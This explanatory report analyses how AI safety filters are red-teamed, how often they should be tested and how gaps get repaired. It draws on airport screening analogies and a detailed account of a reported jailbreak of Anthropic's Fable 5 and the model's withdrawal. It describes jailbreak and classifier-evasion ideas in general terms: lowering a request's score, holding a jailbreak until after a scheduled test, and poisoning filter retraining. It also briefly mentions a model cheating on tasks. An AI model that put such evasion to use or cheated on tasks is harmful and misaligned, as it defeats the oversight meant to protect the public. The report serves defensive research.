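The strongest argument for safety cases is that a developer can make one without proving that no jailbreak exists. The developer has to show that the attackers in its threat model lack the time, skill or money to find and use a jailbreak, or that it would probably catch them first. Red-team results are evidence of how hard a jailbreak is to find and use. Writing out the argument also lets critics challenge a particular step.

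OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-5.6 is similar to a safety case. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, but argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards can interrupt the chain. In a cyberattack, the model would have to work through dozens to hundreds of turns. If each turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would do worse work and the attacker would need exponentially more resources.

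That last step is weak, because an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need a new one at each turn, and AISI often found universal jailbreaks within hours. A jailbreak doesn't necessarily make the model worse at the task either. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the best jailbreak OpenAI found, compared with 83.6% without it.

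With the safeguards on, this attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% result covers only this one attack, which OpenAI had already studied, so OpenAI's argument depends heavily on fixing jailbreaks quickly and catching the accounts that use them. Outsiders can't fully check either, because the complete safeguards report is internal.

The two sides disagree about whether the effort testers spend is a good guide to the effort an attacker would need. AISI had inside information, so a criminal might need much longer than it did. But a criminal might think of an attack that no tester tried, and the hours testers spent on familiar attacks are poor evidence of how likely that is.

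The sceptics have the better case against a bare announcement that nobody found a jailbreak. A published safety case could instead give a figure that a later test could prove wrong, such as the number of hours an expert with ordinary access would need to find one.

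## When should filters be tested, and how often?

A red-team result describes a system on the day of the test. By the time FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI had changed the safeguards that AISI broke. An unchanged filter can also become easier to beat as attackers learn new techniques. Developers therefore have to decide when to repeat a test as well as how to design it.

### Before release, after a change, on a date, or all the time

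Testing before release can find gaps that exist from the start before outsiders can exploit them. The developer has to test the version it is about to release, which doesn't always happen. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are sufficient, based partly on red-team campaigns against earlier filters. It warns that the deployed filters are smaller and aim for fewer false positives, so they may be less robust. AISI was also unable to check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

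Replaying old attacks on the new version is a partial remedy. Programmers call this a regression test, because it checks that the new version can still do what the old one could. Anthropic kept attacks from its bounty that had drawn out detailed answers. The earlier filters blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. Such a test is easy to repeat, but it includes no attacks designed for the new filter.

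A test before release also has to last long enough. Each successful team in Anthropic's public demonstration needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The demonstration would have produced no universal jailbreak if it had ended after five days.

After release, some events call for a test straight away. A new model may understand an encoding that the old one couldn't, and a new filter version may miss something its predecessor caught. A new tool adds a channel for attacks, and a newly published technique gives attackers a method that no earlier test included. When the bakery connects its chatbot to e-mail, it should test the filter on that channel before customers can use it, even if the next scheduled test is only a month away. These extra tests happen only if somebody notices the change and realises that it matters.

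Tests on fixed dates help catch changes that nobody noticed, such as a scan that an employee switched off or a gradual shift in what customers ask for. They also prompt the developer to reconsider its threat model, which can go out of date without any single event that draws attention to it.

Bounties and monitoring run all the time, so they can pick up new techniques between tests. A bounty works if the person who finds a jailbreak would rather have the reward than keep the jailbreak or sell it. Monitoring can reveal attacks that no tester imagined, because the attacks come from real users. However, it finds an attack only after somebody has used it, and only if a reviewer or a program flags it as suspicious.

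### How long does a gap stay open?

Suppose that a developer tests a filter every *T* days, and that each test has a chance *p* of finding a particular gap. If the gap opens at a random moment, the next test is *T*/2 days away on average. It takes 1/*p* tests on average to find the gap, and every test after the first adds another *T* days. The average time until discovery is therefore

*T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1) × *T* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

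| Days between tests | Chance that each test finds the gap | Average days until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.5 | 135 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.02 | about 50 |

Monthly tests cut the 135 days to 45. Quarterly tests that find the gap 90% of the time do almost as well with a third as many tests, so improving a test can help as much as running it more often. The last row could describe daily monitoring that has only a 2% chance of detecting the gap each day.

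Testing at the moment of a change removes the wait for the first test. If a new tool opens a gap and the developer tests that day and every 90 days afterward, the average in the first row falls from 135 days to 90, and half of such gaps never reach a user.

The formula assumes the tests are independent, meaning that missing a gap in one test doesn't change the chance of missing it in the next. Repeating the same test breaks this assumption. Suppose a fixed set of prompts reveals half of all gaps every time and can never reveal the other half. On average *p* is still 0.5, but the gaps the prompts can reveal stay open for 45 days and the others stay open forever.

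Less extreme differences also matter. If half the gaps have a 90% chance of discovery at each quarterly test and the rest have a 10% chance, a gap stays open for an average of 455 days, instead of 135 if every gap had a 50% chance. Almost all of that comes from the hard gaps, which stay open for an average of 855 days. Running the same tests monthly would still leave those open for 285 days. New testers and techniques are the better remedy, since they can raise the chance of finding the gaps that the usual test misses. Daily monitoring has the same weakness as more frequent testing, because a program that can't detect an attack on the first day will probably keep missing it.

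This formula covers only the time until discovery, but users can exploit the gap until somebody repairs it. If the repair takes *R* days, the average total exposure is *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) + *R*.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's safeguards report combines all four kinds of timing. The company promised to reassess its whole argument at least once a year. If it learns of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, has 30 days to investigate and take corrective action. The officer must also review the safeguards before Anthropic releases a novel model, puts an existing one into a new kind of product, or offers a new form of access that makes safeguards harder to enforce, such as letting customers retrain the model.

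These are promises to review the evidence, and a review need not include a new red-team test. The list of events that require one before release doesn't include a new version of the filter, although Anthropic did test its release candidates in 2025. Anthropic also promised to keep checking that the safeguards work equally well across its products, which could reveal a channel where a filter is missing.

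In the report, Anthropic forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic says it can often make a quick repair within 1 to 10 days. If each repair took 10 days and no two jailbreaks overlapped, about four to seven public jailbreaks would reach the forecast's yearly maximum. A single jailbreak could do so if it forced Anthropic to redesign the system, which Anthropic estimates takes weeks to months.

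Outsiders could test part of this forecast, because Anthropic counts a jailbreak as public if an ordinary internet search will find it. But they would also have to judge whether a jailbreak was "highly effective", which Anthropic concedes is often unclear even to the company. The forecast also leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find one long before the bounty hunters do.

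### The standing bounty

That judgement depends on the bounty attracting skilled people. In 2025 Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from the top payment. It also planned to watch black markets, since a bounty is less likely to work if a jailbreak sells for more elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) puts the maximum at $35,000, or $700 an hour on the same assumption. People can apply at any time and, once accepted, submit reports whenever they like. They get free access to a test version with the same model and filters as Anthropic's most advanced public system. The test version is supposed to change along with the product, so participants don't end up testing an outdated filter. Anthropic also runs occasional contests on filters it hasn't released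 yet.

The bounty covers much less than the filters do. Like the public demonstration, it uses a fixed set of harmful questions, here about biology, so it won't reveal a harm that Anthropic forgot. It also doesn't pay for ordinary software flaws, which have a separate reporting process. It may therefore miss attacks that combine software flaws with the weaknesses it does pay for, like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent.

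Anthropic also runs its monitoring programs on bounty traffic to see how many successful attacks they detect, which gives a rough estimate of *p* for monitoring. The estimate may be too high because bounty hunters have permission to attack and little reason to hide, while a criminal would try to look like an ordinary customer.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether each developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so.

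The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and describe how it uses third parties to judge whether its safeguards work. The provisions on the framework and the audit don't mention filters specifically or set a schedule for testing them, so they leave the timing to the developer. An auditor could report that a developer had skipped two of the quarterly red-team tests it promised, but a developer that promised one test every two years and kept to that would probably comply.

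The Senate's version also contains two triggers, but neither fits filters well. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, but replacing only the filter would probably not count as modifying the model. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The definition covers events such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, so a universal jailbreak that a tester finds before anybody misuses it would apparently not qualify.

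The audit could still improve testing indirectly. A company that knows an outsider will compare its promises with its records has a reason to run the tests it announced, though it also has a reason to promise less. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a redacted copy and a summary.

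### Covert tests at airports since 2015

US airport checkpoints have been tested repeatedly for much longer than filters have. Undercover testers tried to carry forbidden objects past screeners in the decades before 2001, and they still do. In 2015, auditors working for John Roth, the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, ran such tests at eight airports. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. If those tests were a fair sample, the true detection rate was probably between 1% and 12%.

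Unnamed officials gave the figure, and the Homeland Security secretary did not confirm it, according to GBH's *Head of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures* (2015). He did reassign the acting head of the TSA and order retraining for screeners. Roth (2015) told a Senate subcommittee in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports.

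Roth says his auditors had no special knowledge or training, so the TSA can't blame the results on the testers' expertise. A former TSA chief had once described the agency's own red-teamers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth also says the results were not unexpected. His office had found serious weaknesses in scanners in 2011, in access to secure areas in 2012 and in baggage screening in 2014. Baggage screening was no better than in 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment in between.

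In 2019 the GAO examined how two TSA offices ran the agency's covert tests. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system and used current intelligence to help choose its scenarios. Security Operations tested whether screeners followed procedures, and its managers chose scenarios mainly by professional judgement. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through the PreCheck lanes, where approved passengers get lighter screening, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used in 2017 involved those lanes.

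The tests were also easy to recognise. Security Operations had local staff run tests at their own airports and sent headquarters teams to repeat some of them. The GAO analysed about 15,600 results and found that screeners at checkpoints consistently did better when local staff ran the test. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint while it was going on. At another, a screener said that staff often knew about a test because the same bag kept coming through. (For checked baggage, the local and headquarters results were close enough to meet the TSA's standard.)

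A developer makes the equivalent mistake by testing a filter on prompts from its training data.

Inspection took more care to keep its tests a surprise. It told an airport's security director about a test only just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round, because word would spread. It also limited how soon testers could return to the same airport.

### Findings that nobody acted on

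Even a well-run test achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it finds. Between 2015 and September 2018, Inspection submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new TSA process for fixing them. According to the GAO, the TSA had closed one, two years after its submission, because an office had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three of them had waited months for anyone to take charge. The TSA had taken interim measures for some. The process had no deadlines, and staff changes alone delayed one repair by more than two years.

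The TSA was also slow to carry out the Inspector General's recommendations. His office tested 20 airports in 2017 and made eight recommendations, all of which the TSA accepted. By June 2019 the TSA had carried out one of them, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019).

With delays like these, testing more often helps little. If a repair takes two years, switching from quarterly to monthly tests (at *p* = 0.5) reduces the average time a gap stays open from 865 days to 775, or about 10%. Keeping quarterly tests but halving the repair time would reduce it by 42%.

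According to the GAO, the TSA now has 60 days after a vulnerability is reported to put someone in charge of it and make a plan for dealing with it. The TSA reviews progress every quarter and refers late cases to its top managers. After concluding that its old results were too unreliable for national analysis, the agency started a new program in March 2020 with specially trained teams and standardised test objects. The GAO considers all nine of its recommendations implemented. That confirms the new procedures exist, but the detection rates are secret, so the public can't tell whether screeners now find more weapons.

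A House bill in the Congressional Record (2019) would have given the TSA two testing programs. One would run at least three projects a year to look for new weaknesses. The other would use the same types of threat for years, so that officials could see whether screening was improving. Filter developers need both kinds of testing. They need new attacks to find routes that a fixed set would miss, and they need a fixed set to measure progress, because when the attacks change every time, a falling success rate may only mean that the latest attacks were weaker.

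### Random timing

Attackers can plan around predictable security. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita and Jain, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that began scheduling police at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007. It randomizes where checkpoints are placed on the roads into the airport and which routes dog patrols take through the terminals.

ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the police commit to a strategy and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. An attacker who watches for months can learn how often the police guard each road, but not which roads they will guard tomorrow.

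Take an invented airport with two roads and enough police for one checkpoint. An attack by road A would do 3 units of harm and an attack by road B would do 1, and a checkpoint stops any attack on its road. If the police always guard A, the attacker uses B and does 1 unit of harm. If they toss a coin each day, the attacker uses A and does 1.5 on average. Now let them guard A on a share *x* of days. The expected harm is 3(1 − *x*) by road A and *x* by road B, and the police do best when the two are equal:

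3(1 − *x*) = *x*, so *x* = 0.75

An attack on either road then does 0.75 units of harm on average, less than under the other two plans. Random patrols work best when the police weight them by risk.

ARMOR also allows for uncertainty about what kind of attacker the police face and lets officers override the schedule. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that it would be hard to show whether the patrols have prevented one.

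Unlike a patrol, a filter test doesn't stop an attack by itself, but an attacker who knows the schedule can still benefit by saving a new jailbreak until the day after a test. With quarterly tests and *p* = 0.5, the jailbreak then lasts 180 days on average before discovery instead of 135. Choosing every test date completely at random wouldn't solve this, because the gaps between tests would sometimes be very long and the average time to discovery would be 180 days for every attacker.

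Picking a random day within each quarter is a better compromise. If a gap opens at a random time, this adds at most a twelfth of the interval, or about a week, to the average wait for the next test. It also makes the test harder to prepare for. A developer that knows the date of an outside test could lower its filter's threshold for that day to block more attacks, then raise it again. If the testers announce only the quarter, the developer would have to keep the threshold low for up to three months to get the same score, and would refuse many more of its customers' harmless requests during that time.

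## What happened when a new route past a deployed filter was reported?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By the end of that week, Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, the US government had imposed export controls, and Anthropic had withdrawn the model worldwide. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new filter.

### What Anthropic knew before the release

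Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep that ability from the public. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams.

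The Hacker News (2026) describes two of the tests that Anthropic reported at launch. In an internal test, the filters stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but the test didn't include any attempt to evade the filters. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful requests. Those requests were single messages about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and evading defences. That list doesn't include finding vulnerabilities, which the Amazon researchers later got the model to do.

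AISI had more success, developing a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it to long, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic reported these results in the model card for Fable 5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic therefore seems to have known that experts could get past the safeguards, and it said at launch that no model was likely to be completely jailbreak-proof.

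### The safety margin

The safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, makes a filter harder to get past. Suppose that a developer is really worried only about requests that score above 0.6. With the threshold at 0.6, an attacker whose request scores 0.7 needs a disguise that lowers the score by 0.1. With the threshold at 0.3, the disguise has to lower it by 0.4. The drawback is that the filter also blocks everything between 0.3 and 0.6, most of which is harmless. (The numbers are invented.)

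Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Claude model. When a filter fired, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks, and one session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one. In the example, the request could be one that deserves a score of 0.5, which the filter would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

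On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far minor, and that nobody had found a universal one. It is unclear how AISI's jailbreak fits this description. Anthropic may have fixed it before the release, or the jailbreak may have worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

### The withdrawal

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached US officials within days of the launch. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

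On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was using a script to detect the cut-off, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day.

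The government's letter gave no specific national security reason for the order, according to Security Affairs, and Anthropic had to infer from conversations that a jailbreak had prompted it. The company said the order resulted from a "misunderstanding" and that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

CNAS says the United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

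### The new filter and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new filter to block the behaviour it described. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic already knew about this attack while training the filter, and it does not report how well the filter handles variations of the technique.

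Anthropic admits that the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. As a result of the extra flags, ordinary programmers now get answers from a weaker model more often.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

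### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic bases its case mainly on a comparison with weaker models. It says that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also had eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, try to reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all eight succeeded. If so, an attacker could have got everything in the Amazon report from other models. Security staff also do this kind of work every day to protect their own systems.

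This is a strong argument that the findings in the report were harmless, but a weaker one that the technique was. A problem that every model can solve shows little about what the strongest model would do with a harder one. Finding out would require using the same technique to look for vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe such a test.

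The comparison also doesn't change the fact that the filter let through behaviour Anthropic had meant it to block. A miss inside the safety margin does less damage than one outside it, but this one came from a route that the launch tests had not revealed.

Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic's rule for vulnerabilities is hard for a filter to apply. In July, Anthropic said it sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Writing ransomware is prohibited, and debugging is benign. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and low-risk if they could. But a request to check a program for flaws may look the same in both cases, because nobody knows yet what the model will find. A filter that checks the answer can examine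 the flaw, but it still has to estimate whether other models would have found it.

The government has said less in public. CNAS says that the administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner" and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself described the model behind the filter as exceptionally good at hacking. Officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and they couldn't be sure this one would stay narrow. AISI had needed only days to extend its own jailbreak from single exchanges to long tasks. Anthropic's review took two weeks, during which the model would have stayed online.

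The order was a poor fit for the problem. It restricted people by nationality, although an American criminal could use the jailbreak as well as a foreign one. It stopped everybody only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. It also took away the model's help with essays and spreadsheets, which had nothing to do with the bypass. A temporary block on all cybersecurity requests would have targeted the danger more closely, though it would have depended on the same kind of filter that had just failed.

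CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the severity of the jailbreak, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for reproducing reported jailbreaks and testing them on other companies' models. Anthropic ran its own comparison with other companies' models in June, after the shutdown, when it had an obvious commercial reason to find the bypass minor.

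The outside researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the same objection more generally. They write that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set the timetable for updates themselves and don't promise to act. Gleave has been treated this way even though he heads FAR.AI, so a researcher working alone is unlikely to be treated better.

The government and Amazon also took part in the review. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That opinion covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't confirm the comparison with weaker models or the figure of over 99%. No outside test of either claim appears to be public. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 in July, but a bypass as narrow as the one Anthropic describes would not have counted under their 75% rule.

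The bypass itself was probably minor, because the comparison covers eight widely available models and would be easy to disprove if it were false. It is much less certain how much further the technique could have gone. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't answer that question, because officials may have decided either that the bypass had never been dangerous or that the new filter had fixed it.

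### Anthropic's severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

The scale has four parts:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
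- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The scorer can raise the level afterwards, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but can't lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to play down a bad result, although the developer can still set the four scores too low.

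Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very widely used software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The first question on the scale is therefore the one Anthropic used to defend itself in June. It is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but the rating depends heavily on who answers it.

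Four days before Anthropic first outlined its scale, CNAS proposed four measures of its own: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the unblocked material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. These overlap heavily with Anthropic's, and the main practical difference is that CNAS would have government agencies do the scoring.

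### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework covers only cybersecurity. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum planned to try it on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December. The Forum advised against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

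The framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
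| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write it.

Take an invented jailbreak that makes a model find flaws in the software of home routers. At first, no other public tool can find these flaws. The jailbreak is useful only for routers and closely related devices, needs a fairly skilled user, and took a specialist several weeks to discover. Other tools then improve:

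| | At discovery | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that other public tools can find | None | Most | All |
| Capability gain | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 3, but no longer relevant |

The jailbreak works just as well after a year, but an attacker has no reason to use it when an ordinary scanner finds the same flaws. The last sum is irrelevant because the framework doesn't cover jailbreaks that offer nothing beyond existing tools. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still be harmful and that companies should handle it through their usual policies.

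A simple sum can also mislead. If somebody posts the technique online after six months, ease of discovery rises from 1 to 3 and the sum returns to 6, even though the jailbreak now gives attackers far less than it did at first. The Forum seems to have allowed for this, since capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

Each jailbreak is compared with existing tools, including models with weak safeguards. If one company releases a powerful model that anyone can misuse, jailbreaks of every other company's models are therefore rated less severe. Each company could then correctly report that its own jailbreaks add little, even though attackers overall have more help than before.

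A low score can also go out of date. If a technique that scored 0 on one model works on a stronger successor, it may give access to a capability that no other tool has. Developers therefore have a reason to keep testing minor jailbreaks on each new model, even if they don't treat them as urgent.

### How Anthropic loosened the filters

The new cybersecurity filter made Fable 5 stricter in June. Anthropic's next major change made the model less strict about biology. At launch, the biology filter had blocked almost every question on the subject. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

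On 7 August the company announced that it had rewritten the filter's policy with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the new filter rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests. Users can now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

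Fable 5 now answers about 85 of every 100 biology requests that it used to reroute. Most of these were probably harmless, given how much the old filter blocked. But the announcement doesn't give the filter's recall before and after the change. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, so the filter may miss some requests that the old one caught.

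Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, has a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and fewer false positives. Anthropic chose the wider margin because the new model is better at hacking. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* cites the company's claim that false positives fell by 60%, apparently compared with Fable 5. The filters still fire more often than those on Opus 5.

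A wider margin normally blocks more harmless requests, so the two claims seem to conflict. A more accurate filter could explain both, because it would give clearly harmless requests lower scores and keep them out of the margin. Anthropic's definition of false positives may also help explain both. Its documentation for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic does intend to block what falls inside the safety margin, so it may not count harmless requests there as false positives. If it doesn't, a programmer could run into far more than 40% of the earlier blocks.

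Anthropic also reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means what it does in Anthropic's own scale, the company knew of no jailbreak at the top level, CJS-4, but may have known of one at CJS-3. By December Anthropic had Fable 5.2, which Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, included in a new set of public tests. The results Gray Swan announced for it measure how often the model cheats on tasks, not how well its filters work.

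## How can a gap be closed without opening another?

Anthropic's June patch for Fable 5 stopped nearly all uses of the reported technique, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Other patches may stop only the exact attack reported, or weaken the filter against attacks it used to catch.

### The repair cycle

Suppose a customer reports that the bakery's chatbot gives out the secret recipe to anyone who asks in classical Chinese. The owner first has to confirm the report by repeating the request and checking that the answer contains the recipe. If the owner skips this step and adds a harmless conversation to the training data labeled as an attack, the filter will learn to block similar conversations.

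One example is too little to train the new filter on, so the owner has a language model write several hundred variants. If these differ by only a few words, the filter may learn that wording and miss the same request in another style. The owner also needs harmless requests in classical Chinese, such as questions about opening hours, so that the filter doesn't treat the language itself as a sign of harm.

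Retraining adjusts the same parameters that hold what the filter learned before, so it can make the filter worse at catching older attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the old training examples with the new ones can reduce it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) reports that methods for reducing forgetting have had considerable success but come with no formal guarantee. The filter's owner therefore has to test the retrained filter against the old attacks again.

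The check for false positives should include ordinary traffic and additional harmless requests in classical Chinese. If the filter passes, the owner releases it on every channel and keeps the old version as a fallback. Somebody then has to attack the new filter with requests that were not used in the repair, because a real attacker will start changing the request as soon as it stops working.

### Learning from one example

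In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed automating much of this cycle. They argued that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each whole class, since nobody had built a filter that resists every jailbreak. They tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, giving each repair method a few successful examples and having a language model attempt 1,000 variants of each kind.

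The best of the team's five methods retrained the filter, an early version of Llama Guard. After one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. When the team only repeated the original example during training, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it used the full set of variants.

Another method had a language model write text patterns for the system to block. It worked well on the original attacks but lost much more of its effect on altered ones, so it was closer to a patch for one wording.

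All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though retraining added very few refusals. But Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat conversations, which they also used as harmless training examples, so they could easily have missed a filter that had started blocking harmless requests written in the style of an attack.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The team retrained it every week on its own labels for that week's requests. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as with human labels, compared with 95.8% without retraining.

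This works only if new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. If it labels a new attack as harmless, the next round of training reinforces the mistake. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two kinds of attack absent from the data. Attacks may also change faster in reality than in this dataset. Piet and colleagues simulated part of the traffic by drawing jailbreaks from a website in proportion to users' votes, which keeps popular old attacks in circulation.

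*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses rapid response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. The paper also shows that attackers can corrupt the retraining and cause both false positives and misses.

Newer systems automate more of the work. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously retrains a filter on attacks generated by another program, and reports an average recall of 95.0% on nine tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) accumulates knowledge about attacks and reports 93.9% detection across more than ten attack families. Both figures come from the systems' own developers. A filter trained on generated attacks can still miss a kind that the generator never produces.

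### Six repairs at Sangfor

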